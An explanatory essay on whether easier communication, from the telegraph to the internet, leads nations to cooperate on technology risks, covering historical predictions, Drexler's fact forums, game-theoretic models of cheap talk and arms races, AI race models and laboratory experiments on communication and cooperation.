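# Whether better communication and the internet lead to global cooperation on technology risks

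## The claim and its history

The belief that easier communication leads nations to cooperate is about as old as the electric telegraph. The general claim is that people who can talk easily across borders will come to understand one another, and that their nations will then quarrel less and solve more of their common problems. Inventors, statesmen and newspapers said this about the telegraph in the 1840s, and others later said it about radio, the telephone, film and the internet. Since the 1980s, a narrower version has concerned technology risk, the chance that a technology such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on a very large scale. This version holds that a better connected world will also be better at noticing such dangers, agreeing about them and acting together to limit them.

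### The four steps

The strongest version of the claim is that better communication makes joint action against technology risks more likely, even if conflict continues. An engineered pathogen that escaped would harm nearly everyone, including the people of the country that made it, so nearly everyone already has a reason to prevent the escape. If governments still fail to prevent it, that may be because they disagree about the size of the danger or suspect each other's intentions. Cheap communication ought to help with both, because evidence of the danger reaches every country at once and rivals can explain themselves directly. It also lets the people who would have to act find one another and divide up the work.

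The argument is that easier contact leads to shared beliefs, shared beliefs lead to shared goals, and shared goals lead to joint action. Each of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Two governments may communicate constantly and still believe different things about a weapon. They may agree on what it can do and both want it for that reason. Or they may both prefer a world without it, but each build it for fear that the other will.

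Explaining that last failure requires some terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Cooperation broadly means acting together for a result that benefits everyone involved, often by giving something up. Coordination is the easier case. In a coordination game, each party wants to do its part provided the others do theirs. For example, a country gains nothing from telegraph equipment that doesn't work with its neighbours' lines, so it has little reason to break an agreed standard. A prisoner's dilemma is harder, because each party gains by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Two rivals are in this position if each would rather be armed than unarmed whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual disarmament. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, the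 general name for situations in which individual and group interests conflict. Talking clearly helps countries settle on a telegraph standard, but it is much less clear how it helps armed rivals, because a promise to disarm is easy to make and keeping it means giving up an advantage. Much of the disagreement about any particular technology race is about which of these two games it resembles.

Contact can also push people apart by increasing issue polarisation, the distance between groups in their opinions on policy, or affective polarisation, the dislike and distrust that members of one political group feel for another. The two need not move together, since voters of rival parties may hold nearly the same view of nuclear power and still loathe each other. Policy differences make it harder to agree on shared goals, while distrust can block joint action even among people who want the same thing.

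### From the telegraph to the Net

The Times of London predicted in 1845 that the telegraph would bring the whole population of Britain "under one roof, and into one room". Bektaş (2011), in *Futurism, Universalism, and the Moral Agency of the Electric Telegraph*, collects this and many later forecasts. When engineers laid a cable between Dover and Calais in August 1850, the same newspaper predicted that instant communication would unite Britain and France in such a "community of interests" that they would cooperate to keep the peace of the world. This forecast already included contact, goals and action, but not beliefs.

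At a London dinner in 1856, Samuel Morse, the American inventor of a telegraph system, proposed replacing the American motto *E Pluribus Unum* with a new one for the telegraph, *E Omnibus Unum*, the unity of all. Morse had a business interest in saying so, but Bektaş points out that people without one shared his excitement. The Earl of Carlisle argued that the telegraph would remove the excuse for war, on the assumption that wars come from misunderstanding. Speaking on the Irish coast in 1857, at the start of the first attempt to lay an Atlantic cable, he asked what excuse there could be for war when a "disarming message" and a full explanation could cross the ocean in an instant.

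That attempt failed, and so did the next. A cable did join the two continents in August 1858, and New York celebrated for weeks. In his message to Queen Victoria, which opens *The Origins of International Agreements and Global Media*, President James Buchanan hoped the cable would prove "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship between the kindred nations". He also suggested that all Christian nations declare it forever neutral so that messages could pass even during hostilities, though perpetual peace would have made this unnecessary. The Queen's ninety-eight-word message had taken more than sixteen hours to transmit. The line went dead after a few hundred messages, and there was no lasting connection until 1866.

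At a telegraph jubilee in 1887, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that Ireland's demand for its own parliament was an "utter scientific absurdity" because Dublin could now send its complaints to London at 462 words a minute. But Irish nationalists wanted to govern themselves, and faster communication with London did not change that. Most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922.

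Radio prompted similar predictions. In *Marconi's Plans for the World*, Narodny (1912) reported the Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi as saying that the wireless era "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". The remark became famous as a failed prediction because the First World War began less than two years later. But it is a poor example of the claim, because Marconi offered no argument about nations understanding one another. His other predictions in the interview mostly concern wireless power transmission, which he expected to bring industry into public ownership.

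J. J. Carty, an engineer at the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, made the full argument. The Washington Herald's *Wireless Talk Over World Will Bring Universal Peace, Telephone Expert Predicts* (1920) quotes his forecast, fifteen months after the armistice, that a world telephone system would end war. He thought easy calls between continents would break down national suspicion and misunderstanding and lead people to adopt a common language. Henry Ford wrote in 1929 that film, radio and the aeroplane would soon bring the world to "complete understanding", and eventually to a United States of the World. The idea entered official policy in 1945, when the states that founded UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, undertook to increase the means of communication between their peoples for the sake of mutual understanding.

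The internet's early enthusiasts mostly repeated Carty's claim. Elon University's database of predictions includes two examples. In an October 1993 interview, Harley Hahn, a writer of popular books about the internet, called the Net "our best hope" for a global community in which everybody gets along. Hahn said that people who can communicate freely will want to be peaceful. Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *Being Digital* (1995) that digital technology could be "a natural force drawing people into greater world harmony". He reasoned that children online could choose friends and collaborators regardless of where they lived, and so would grow up without many of the old prejudices. In a later lecture, *Being Global*, Negroponte promised "global understanding and peace" from worldwide access.

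The official statement closest to the technology-risk version of the claim is Gore (1994), *Remarks prepared for delivery by U.S. Vice President Al Gore*, which presents communication as a remedy for a common danger rather than for war. Gore asked a telecommunications conference in Buenos Aires to help build a worldwide network of networks. He said it would greatly improve nations' ability to cooperate and lead to better solutions to environmental problems and, in the end, a stronger sense of "shared stewardship" of the planet.

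### What the wars prove

The American Civil War began less than three years after Buchanan's message, between two halves of a country that the telegraph already connected. The Franco-Prussian War and both world wars followed, and the forecasts of the 1990s were followed by wars in Congo, Iraq and Ukraine. These wars refute Carty's prediction that war would end. They do not refute the strongest form of the claim, which is only that communication makes peace or cooperation more likely than it would otherwise be. Testing that would require knowing how many wars would have happened in the same decades without the telegraph, which nobody knows. Sceptics who blame the telegraph for the wars lack this comparison too. Bektaş likewise concludes that it is hard to tell whether the telegraph hastened or delayed these conflicts, and that each needs to be judged separately.

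We learn more from who used the telegraph than from how many wars there were. The Ottoman sultan Abdülhamid II had an elaborate telegraph office in his palace, where he received his spies' reports, and he could have a distant governor dismissed or arrested almost at once. His opponents, the Young Turks, organised over the same network and ended his reign in 1909; Talat Pasha, one of their leaders, had started out as a telegraph clerk. Bektaş also calls the telegraph a key instrument in organising the massacres of Armenians in 1915. Indian nationalists were encouraged by telegraphed news of Japan's victory over Russia in 1905. In these cases, easier communication helped people act together, but they already shared a goal and were acting against somebody else. The optimists assumed that communication would unite humanity as a whole, which the technology does not guarantee.

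### Drexler's argument about dangerous technologies

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, applied the claim to technology risk. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced a wide public to nanotechnology, which he defined as machines that build things atom by atom, and warned of dangers including the deliberate misuse of self-copying machines. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to pursue the book's programme, lists two schemes for better public argument among his safeguards, along with sealed laboratories and open development by a large consortium. The two schemes are the fact forum and hypertext publishing, which the book covers in chapters 13 and 14.

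Drexler starts from the premise that competition makes it virtually impossible to stop a powerful technology. He concludes that society must get better at foresight, which he thinks bad procedure undermines. Governments appoint expert committees that meet in secret, their opponents promote rival experts, and reporters relay both sides' claims directly to the public, so people judge a statement by who made it. A dull technical question, such as how likely a reactor is to melt down, then becomes a quarrel about motives, because neither side can see how the other could honestly disagree. In the terms used above, issue polarisation turns into affective polarisation.

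The fact forum is meant to interrupt this. Drexler took the idea from the scientist Arthur Kantrowitz, whose version journalists had called a "science court". Each side begins by listing the facts it considers most important. A referee then leads both sides through argument, cross-examination and negotiation to look for statements both will accept. Where they still differ, a panel from neighbouring fields writes down what seems to be known and what remains uncertain. Both sides have a say in choosing the panel, and the forum recommends no policy. Kantrowitz tried the procedure at the University of California at Berkeley with a geneticist and a biochemist who disagreed about birth defects and genetic hazards at Love Canal, a chemical dump. They argued before a panel of graduate students and, over several weeks, agreed on eleven statements of fact. One dispute between two scientists is weak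 evidence, but it shows that declared opponents can agree on some facts.

Forums are slow and can handle only a few questions. Drexler looked to hypertext for the rest, meaning text with links that a reader can follow by pointing at them. He was writing some years before the World Wide Web existed and had in mind Xanadu, a system designed by a group around the computing pioneer Theodor Nelson. When a paper journal prints a false claim and another journal refutes it a year later, a reader who finds the claim in a library will probably never see the refutation, and more people come to believe the error. In the system Drexler describes, links run in both directions, so a critic can attach an objection to the faulty passage and anyone who opens that passage afterwards can see it. The author can answer the objection, or revise the text and mark the old version as retracted. Following a reference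 takes about a second, where a library search takes minutes or days, so errors are corrected much faster.

Drexler thought the least vivid effect was perhaps the most important: a lack of objections could become evidence for an argument. In print, it is weak evidence, because short criticisms are hard to publish and harder to find. Where objecting is easy, an argument that has stood for some time with no good objection attached has earned some trust. Readers on opposite sides can all see this, which is how agreement on the facts is supposed to widen.

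Drexler's account of how contact produces shared beliefs is far better than anything in the telegraph speeches. Carlisle assumed that people would believe explanations once they arrived, whereas Drexler describes a way to discredit bad ones. But his account depends on the assumption that people disagree mainly about facts. He granted that some would oppose him because their values differed, but he expected this to be much less common. If he was right, agreeing on the facts would bring people most of the way to shared goals, but if rivals want different things, even a perfect fact forum would only clarify what they are fighting over.

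Drexler foresaw that the system would fill with lies and rubbish, and he proposed that readers screen them out by relying on publishers and reviewers they respect. But readers who respect different reviewers may then see different objections. The mechanism works only if opposing camps leave each other's criticism visible, and Drexler gives no strong reason why they would.

Links on the Web run in one direction only, so an ordinary web page does not show its readers who has criticised it. The Foresight Institute still had "back links and filtering" on the agenda of a working meeting in November 1995. The internet's record since then is therefore only a partial test of what Drexler proposed. He meant the forums and the hypertext to help democracies choose well, and he did not expect better debate to settle rivalry between states. Elsewhere in the book he argues that negotiated and verifiable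 arms limits could not cope with nanotechnology, and he puts his hopes in automated defences that would protect every side while threatening none.

### Bostrom's single decision-maker

That something else might be a single authority. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), by a philosopher then at Oxford, defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It might be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Its appeal is that it could solve problems that many independent powers perhaps cannot, such as an arms race in weapons that could cause human extinction. Bostrom calls these coordination problems, though in the stricter terms used here an arms race will often be a prisoner's dilemma.

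Bostrom writes that some anticipated technologies "might facilitate the creation of a singleton", and he lists communication technologies among them, alongside surveillance, lie detection, mind control and AI. He gives no separate argument for communication technologies, and his wording does not show that he believes communication leads to unity. He adds that wider use of cryptography, itself a way of communicating, could make centralised kinds of singleton harder to form.

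Bostrom comes closer to the claim in a different passage, where he suggests that if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, they would together count as a singleton even without a common government. A moral code could have a similar effect if it told its followers to favour one another, since outsiders would then gain by joining. Shared goals would then produce joint action with nobody in charge. But Bostrom does not say that communication would bring the values together, and the moral code works only if people can monitor and enforce compliance, which takes more than communication. His historical examples, the League of Nations and the United Nations, both grew out of world wars rather than better communication. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but he did not assume that it would be a good one. When a single state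 goes bad, others can resist it or take in its refugees, but nobody would be outside a bad singleton to do either.

### Early doubts

Henry David Thoreau objected in *Walden* (1854), before the Atlantic cable existed, that Americans were hurrying to build a telegraph from Maine to Texas when the two states might have nothing important to say to each other. He called new inventions "improved means to an unimproved end". He expected the telegraph to carry mostly gossip, which would not change people's beliefs about serious matters, but he did not predict that it would do harm.

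In 1962, the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan described a world joined by electronic communication as a "global village." According to *The myth of the Digital Earth between fragmentation and wholeness* (2014), he never imagined the village as free of conflict, but American free-market advocates used the phrase in the 1990s to promise a harmonious world market, and Al Gore called the internet the infrastructure for it.

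McLuhan said in 1967 that the global village "absolutely insures maximal disagreement on all points". In another statement that year, he called the village more divisive than nationalism had ever been: "Village is fission, not fusion". Kuhns includes both quotations in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*. McLuhan was less gloomy by 1969, when he told *Playboy* that the village made both disagreement and "creative dialog" inevitable.

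McLuhan gave his reasons in a television interview, *Marshall McLuhan in Conversation with Mike McManus* (1977). He said there was no evidence that people like each other more as they get closer. In his view, closeness tests people's tolerance and threatens their sense of identity, and violence is a way of recovering that identity. He named radio as one of the century's great causes of violence and called Hitler "entirely a radio man". McLuhan offered no data, and "no evidence" is a sweeping claim. Still, he and Carty made opposite, testable predictions about what happens to distrust when contact becomes easy.

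### Which evidence tests which step

No single method can test all four steps. Game theory predicts when talk will change what self-interested parties do, and laboratory games played for money test whether people behave as predicted. Both take the parties' goals as given and are used to study whether joint action follows. Some experiments study the same question by having AI programs play such games with one another. Others study shared beliefs instead, by having an AI program mediate between people who disagree.

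Experiments on social media users test whether contact brings beliefs together or drives opinions and feelings apart. Natural experiments rely on accidents of timing or geography, such as where cables first came ashore, instead of random assignment. They compare places that got the internet or mobile phones early with similar places that got them late, which is the closest we have to the comparison missing for the telegraph and the wars of its era. Surveys repeated over decades can show whether beliefs and goals have grown more alike across countries, but seldom why. Publication records show whether scientists who can reach each other cheaply do more research together, which is a modest and mostly friendly kind of joint action. The only evidence on joint action between rival governments is the history of hotlines, scientists' meetings and treaties, and the short record of talks about AI.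 These cases are few and were not randomly assigned, but they are the only ones in which governments had something dangerous to give up.

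## What game theory says about when talking helps

Whether talk changes anything depends on what each side would gain by breaking its word. Game theory applies mostly to the last step of the claim, from shared goals to joint action, though one famous theorem concerns shared beliefs.

### Two states and a dangerous technology

Suppose two states can each race to build a dangerous technology or restrain themselves, and each must choose without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each pair is the payoff to the state choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to its rival.

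| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best result for both states, but a state that restrains alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it believes that its rival will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is above 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it would prefer that both states restrain.

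Game theorists call this coordination game a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The first name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch rabbits alone. The game has two equilibria, both sides restraining and both racing, in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Mistrust alone can lead two states to race. If a call between their leaders raises each side's confidence that the other will restrain from 60% to 70%, the race ends without either side changing its goals. This is the best case for the optimists, because a small gain in trust is enough.

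### Whether a promise carries information

The mathematician Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the call should achieve nothing. A state that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival races, so it too wants the rival to restrain and will promise restraint just as an honest state would. The listener hears the same promise either way. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

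*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the standard account of messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. Such a message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. When two friends want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the message is both, because a friend who lied would eat alone. In the game above, "We will restrain" is self-committing, since a state whose rival restrains does best to restrain too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), but Aumann argues that it isn't self-signalling.

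Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. Charness supplies an argument for this. If a state is confident that its rival will believe its promise of restraint, it expects the rival to hold back, and it then does better by keeping the promise than by breaking it. Promises therefore hold when both sides expect them to, but talk has no effect when both expect lies. Either expectation is self-consistent, so the question is how people actually behave. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether the speaker chooses an action before or after choosing the message. Aumann's objection is strongest when the decision to race comes first. Charness's experiments support this, as messages worked far better when the sender had not yet acted. That favours talking early, before a government has committed itself to a programme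 and has reason to mislead others about it.

Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, proved that long conversations can reach results that a single message cannot, even when one side knows more than the other. This is a reason to prefer permanent contact to occasional summits. But Farrell and Rabin argue that even unlimited talk does not reliably lead to an efficient result. Two states may both want a treaty but each insist on the version that suits it better, such as one limiting the weapons in which the other leads. If each announces its own preferred plan, the announcements don't settle which one to adopt, and the haggling can use up much of what the states would have gained from agreement.

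### When racing pays whatever the rival does

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because whoever gets the technology alone can dominate the other, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival restrains, racing yields 5 and restraint 4. If the rival races, racing yields 2 and restraint 0. Racing is better in both cases, so even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint will race. Farrell and Rabin ask whether the players can talk their way out of this dilemma, and answer "Clearly not". A promise to restrain now fails both of their tests.

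They add that people playing for moderate stakes often treat the prisoner's dilemma as a coordination game, apparently because they like to cooperate with someone who cooperates. Repeated dealings may help too. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, Song, Shen and Han (2025) simulated populations whose members can signal an intention to cooperate before playing a form of prisoner's dilemma, and who then tend to copy whoever earns more. When any player could meet any other, cheap talk alone could sustain cooperation only if payoffs had little influence on whom the players copied. When players on a grid met only their four neighbours, cheap talk could sustain cooperation if thinking about the other's signal reduced a player's payoff by neither too little nor too much. Governments are more like the players on the grid, because they are few and deal with the same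 rivals for decades. But the simulated players survive being cheated and play again, whereas a state might not survive if a rival cheated and gained a decisive weapon.

Changing the payoffs is a more dependable remedy. Suppose inspectors sometimes catch states that race, so that racing carries an expected penalty t, equal to the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Racing now yields 5 − t against a rival that restrains and 2 − t against one that races. If t is below 1, racing is still better whatever the rival does. If t is between 1 and 2, each state does best by matching its rival, so the states are in a coordination game again and talk can help. If t is above 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does, and talk is unnecessary. With a fine of 4, the chance of detection must exceed 25% for talk to help, and above 50% talk is no longer needed.

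Within the middle range, better detection can make up for a lack of trust. A state restrains itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least 2 − t. With the same fine, it must be 80% confident in its rival if the chance of detection is 30%, but only 40% confident if the chance of detection is 40%. Communication technology may therefore matter more for verification than for persuasion. For example, a satellite link that carries evidence of a rival's activity from an inspected site could do more for restraint than a better telephone line between presidents.

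The fine in this example is unrealistic because no court can collect one from a great power. A treaty can use trade penalties, as the Montreal Protocol did for ozone-destroying chemicals, but between two armed rivals the most likely punishment is that the injured side starts racing too. That only deters cheating if the injured side finds out in time to catch up. Verification can help by reducing the gain from cheating rather than raising the penalty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that checks on AI agreements do this by making it harder for a cheater to build a large lead.

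Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long an agreement can last between two countries that pause frontier AI development while their stock of computing power keeps growing. Voluntary restraint is possible as long as each country's gain from cooperation at least covers the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to deter cheating. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, so the other has less time to respond and must monitor more closely. In Gan's main example, in which the weaker country starts six months behind, the agreement can hold until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about month 32, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, but agreements plausibly become harder to sustain for any technology that gets easier to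 build during a pause. Even with adequate monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's game, so the countries would still need to talk to coordinate on restraint.

Gan treats monitoring only as an expense. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness that reassures a rival can also endanger the state being inspected. An inspector who can confirm that a laboratory is idle may also learn where to aim a missile. Cheaper sensors and data links don't remove that danger and may increase it.

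### Which game a technology race resembles

Theorists disagree about which of these games governments are playing. Robert Jervis's 1978 article is a standard work on how one state's defences can frighten another. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that Jervis analysed this problem both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a pessimistic conclusion about AI. It models two competing economies, each with a payoff equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability, each cuts safety to the lowest workable level. But the payoff doesn't include safety, so this result follows almost directly from assuming that governments care only about capability. The model describes a government that treats the risk of an accident as somebody else's problem or as too distant to matter.

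*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous that both sides would prefer joint restraint. Verification then only needs to raise each side's confidence in the other's restraint above a threshold, which may be far short of certainty. In the first table, if mutual racing is worth 0.5 instead of 2, restraint is the better choice at a confidence of one third instead of two thirds. But the argument also requires that a government see little to gain from racing alone. If it expects to win safely against a rival that has stopped, the payoff from racing alone is 5 again, and greater fear of a mutual race doesn't remove the temptation.

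So part of the dispute is about facts. Suppose the prize for racing alone is 5, but the attempt has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0. The gamble is then worth 3 on average, which is the lone racer's payoff in the first table. With the other payoffs unchanged, any chance of disaster above 20% turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Talk can then help even if neither government believes the other's promises, as long as it convinces both that winning alone is dangerous. Experimenters have used games with a catastrophe threshold to study how precisely players must know the danger. The best theoretical case for Drexler's fact forums is that agreement about the technology can change what each side wants to do. This requires that the danger is real and that rivals who exchange evidence will come to agree about it.

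### Agreeing on facts

A theorem supports that last hope. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with the same prior probabilities, meaning those they would hold before receiving any private information. He proved that if their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if they rest on quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Aumann wrote that two people reach common knowledge if they tell each other their estimates and "trust each other".

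His illustration uses a coin that may be biased. Two people start out thinking every degree of bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Suppose one sees heads and the other sees tails. The first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the second puts it at 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed, they may not agree after one announcement, because an estimate of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. But if they keep announcing their revised estimates, they will eventually agree.

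The proof starts with the set of situations consistent with what is common knowledge, which is the same set for both people. If the first person's estimate is 2/3 in every part of that set that she can tell apart, the probability for the whole set is also 2/3. By the same reasoning, the second person's estimate equals the probability for the whole set. There is only one such probability, so the two estimates must be equal.

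These conditions are hard for governments to meet. Rival ministries may start from different priors, and they seldom trust each other's announcements. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily", and thought that systematic errors of judgement might be one reason.

The theorem concerns probabilities, so even perfect agreement about them would not change anyone's goals. Two governments that both put a new weapon's chance of working at 70% may still disagree about whether to build it. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein convinced the American government that an atomic bomb was possible, the government responded by building one as fast as it could.

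### Why governments mislead each other

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why leaders who know that war is costly don't settle beforehand. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The first would win a war with probability 60%, and fighting would cost each side 10. The first therefore expects a net 50 from war and the second 30, so any deal that gives the first between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. Such a deal exists whenever both sides know the odds and the costs. If they disagree about these because each has private information, they could share it and find the deal, so Fearon asks what stops them from doing so.

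Fearon's first answer is that each side also wants a good share, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. He models a state that can announce, without penalty, what it would go to war over before its rival decides how much to take. However willing it is to fight, the state makes whichever announcement would lead the rival to take least. The rival therefore learns nothing and, unless it picks its demands at random, takes as much as it would have without the announcement. The risk of war is also unchanged.

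The crisis of July 1914 shows how this can happen even with an excellent telegraph network. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not accept military action against Serbia, which was the kind of clear warning the Earl of Carlisle had expected the telegraph to deliver in time. But three days earlier the German foreign secretary had cabled London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Fearon argues that the warnings had little effect because Berlin knew Russia had reason to bluff. The German chancellor was also hiding how strongly he backed Austria, and he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do because the question might have revealed his support.

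Sometimes a state cannot tell a rival the truth about its strength without weakening itself. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies. The Russians would not have believed a bare claim that Japan's forces were good, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A state with a secret weapons programme faces the same difficulty, because the details that would prove its claims are the ones its rival could use.

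A state's announcements become more believable when it backs them with steps that a bluffing state might be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking its leaders' reputation at home. Fearon warns that such signals can themselves raise the risk of war. He allows that reputation can make words believable where states meet often enough in similar disputes. Easier communication doesn't obviously help with any of this, since it makes messages easier to send for bluffing states too.

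Fearon's second answer is the commitment problem, the inability of parties to bind themselves to a deal that each would later gain by breaking. It can cause war even when nobody has a secret. In the example of the disputed territory, suppose that striking first gives a large advantage, so that the first state wins with probability 75% if it attacks and 45% if it waits for the other to attack. The first state expects 65 from striking first, so it will break any deal that gives it less. The second state expects 45 from striking first, so it will break any deal that leaves the first with more than 55. No division satisfies both, although many would be better for both than fighting. Honest discussion between the two governments would not change this.

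A state whose power is growing faces a similar problem. It cannot promise today that it won't press its advantage once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this to superintelligence and argues that a state about to fall permanently behind might attack first. Fearon does agree with the optimists that if two states face only a stag hunt, communication should resolve it easily, which puts him closer to Farrell and Rabin than to Aumann.

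### When knowing more makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which true information can do harm even when rivals share and believe it. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score always wins. The winner's technology works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

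With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the model's formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. When capabilities are public, two closely matched teams can see that a little less caution would decide the race, and each cuts safety in response to the other. When teams know only their own capability, the strong ones can be careful because they will probably win anyway.

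The paper's summary states that more information increases the danger, but in some of its results more information reduces it. When enmity is lowered to 0.5 and μ to 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public. Complete ignorance is never worse than the other two cases, but it is unrealistic because a government usually has some idea of how its own programme is going. The practical choice is mostly between private and public knowledge, and either can be more dangerous in the model.

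Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the earlier model's trade-off between safety and speed but limit the race to two states and let luck affect who wins. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. In the earlier model, any lead guarantees a win. Public knowledge of capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. The corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, with high enmity, this happens above a decisiveness of 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, openness about capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does.

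Emery-Xu and colleagues note that decisiveness is hard to measure, but suggest that it rises as a technology matures and the remaining steps become clear. Around 1940, physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission, and nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb could be built. If this pattern holds generally, openness about capabilities is safest early on and most dangerous when the technology is nearly complete, which is also when governments may be most anxious to know where their rivals stand.

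Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases illustrate their model more than they test it. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Washington that a close rival was ahead, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. This fits the model's prediction for when the gap between rivals is small and publicly known. In the missile race of those years, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", American intelligence overestimated the Soviet force, and the United States built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Washington might not have raced if Moscow had backed up its boasts with proof, which is hard to believe of a superpower. The case better supports the simpler point that knowing the Soviet Union had only four missiles would have removed much of the reason to hurry.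 Einstein similarly said that if he had known Germany's bomb project would fail, he would "have done nothing for the bomb".

Both models concern information about how far along a rival is. Verification mainly concerns whether the rival is keeping to the agreed limits, and the penalties in the earlier example depended on that information. The distinction matters for what governments should share, but the two kinds of information can be hard to separate because an inspector who counts a country's chips learns about both.

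When no agreement is in force, seeing a rival's conduct can also spread bad behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a repeated race. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps but carried a growing risk of a setback for that player alone. Among the 338 participants analysed, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and more likely to switch to the safe option after their opponent had played safe. This response to the opponent's last move was the most robust result. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, whereas the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues predict that a player far enough behind will give up. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, after the main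 predictions about risk levels and personal attitudes to risk had failed, and the effect of being ahead or behind was statistically fragile.

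## Laboratory experiments on talk and cooperation

Experiments since the late 1950s have found that talking can help people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although in theory nonbinding talk should make no difference when two strangers play once. In a typical experiment, players earn money according to their choices in a social dilemma, and only some of them can talk beforehand. The experimenter explains the payoffs to everyone, so the players start with the same beliefs about their situation and can easily see which result would suit them all. These experiments therefore test the last step of the claim, from shared goals to joint action.

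### How much talking helps

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 comparisons of cooperation with and without communication. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations (d = 1.01). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average player who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21, or about 89%) than for written messages (d = 0.46, or about 68%). Communication also helped more in larger groups, which is encouraging for problems that involve many countries, although even a large laboratory group is small.

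Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, analysed six decades of experiments with prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Jin and colleagues compared average cooperation across 2,340 studies with almost 230,000 participants, and separately pooled 909 results from studies that changed some feature of a game and measured the effect. Of the nine features they examined, communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments for players' behaviour) raised cooperation most.

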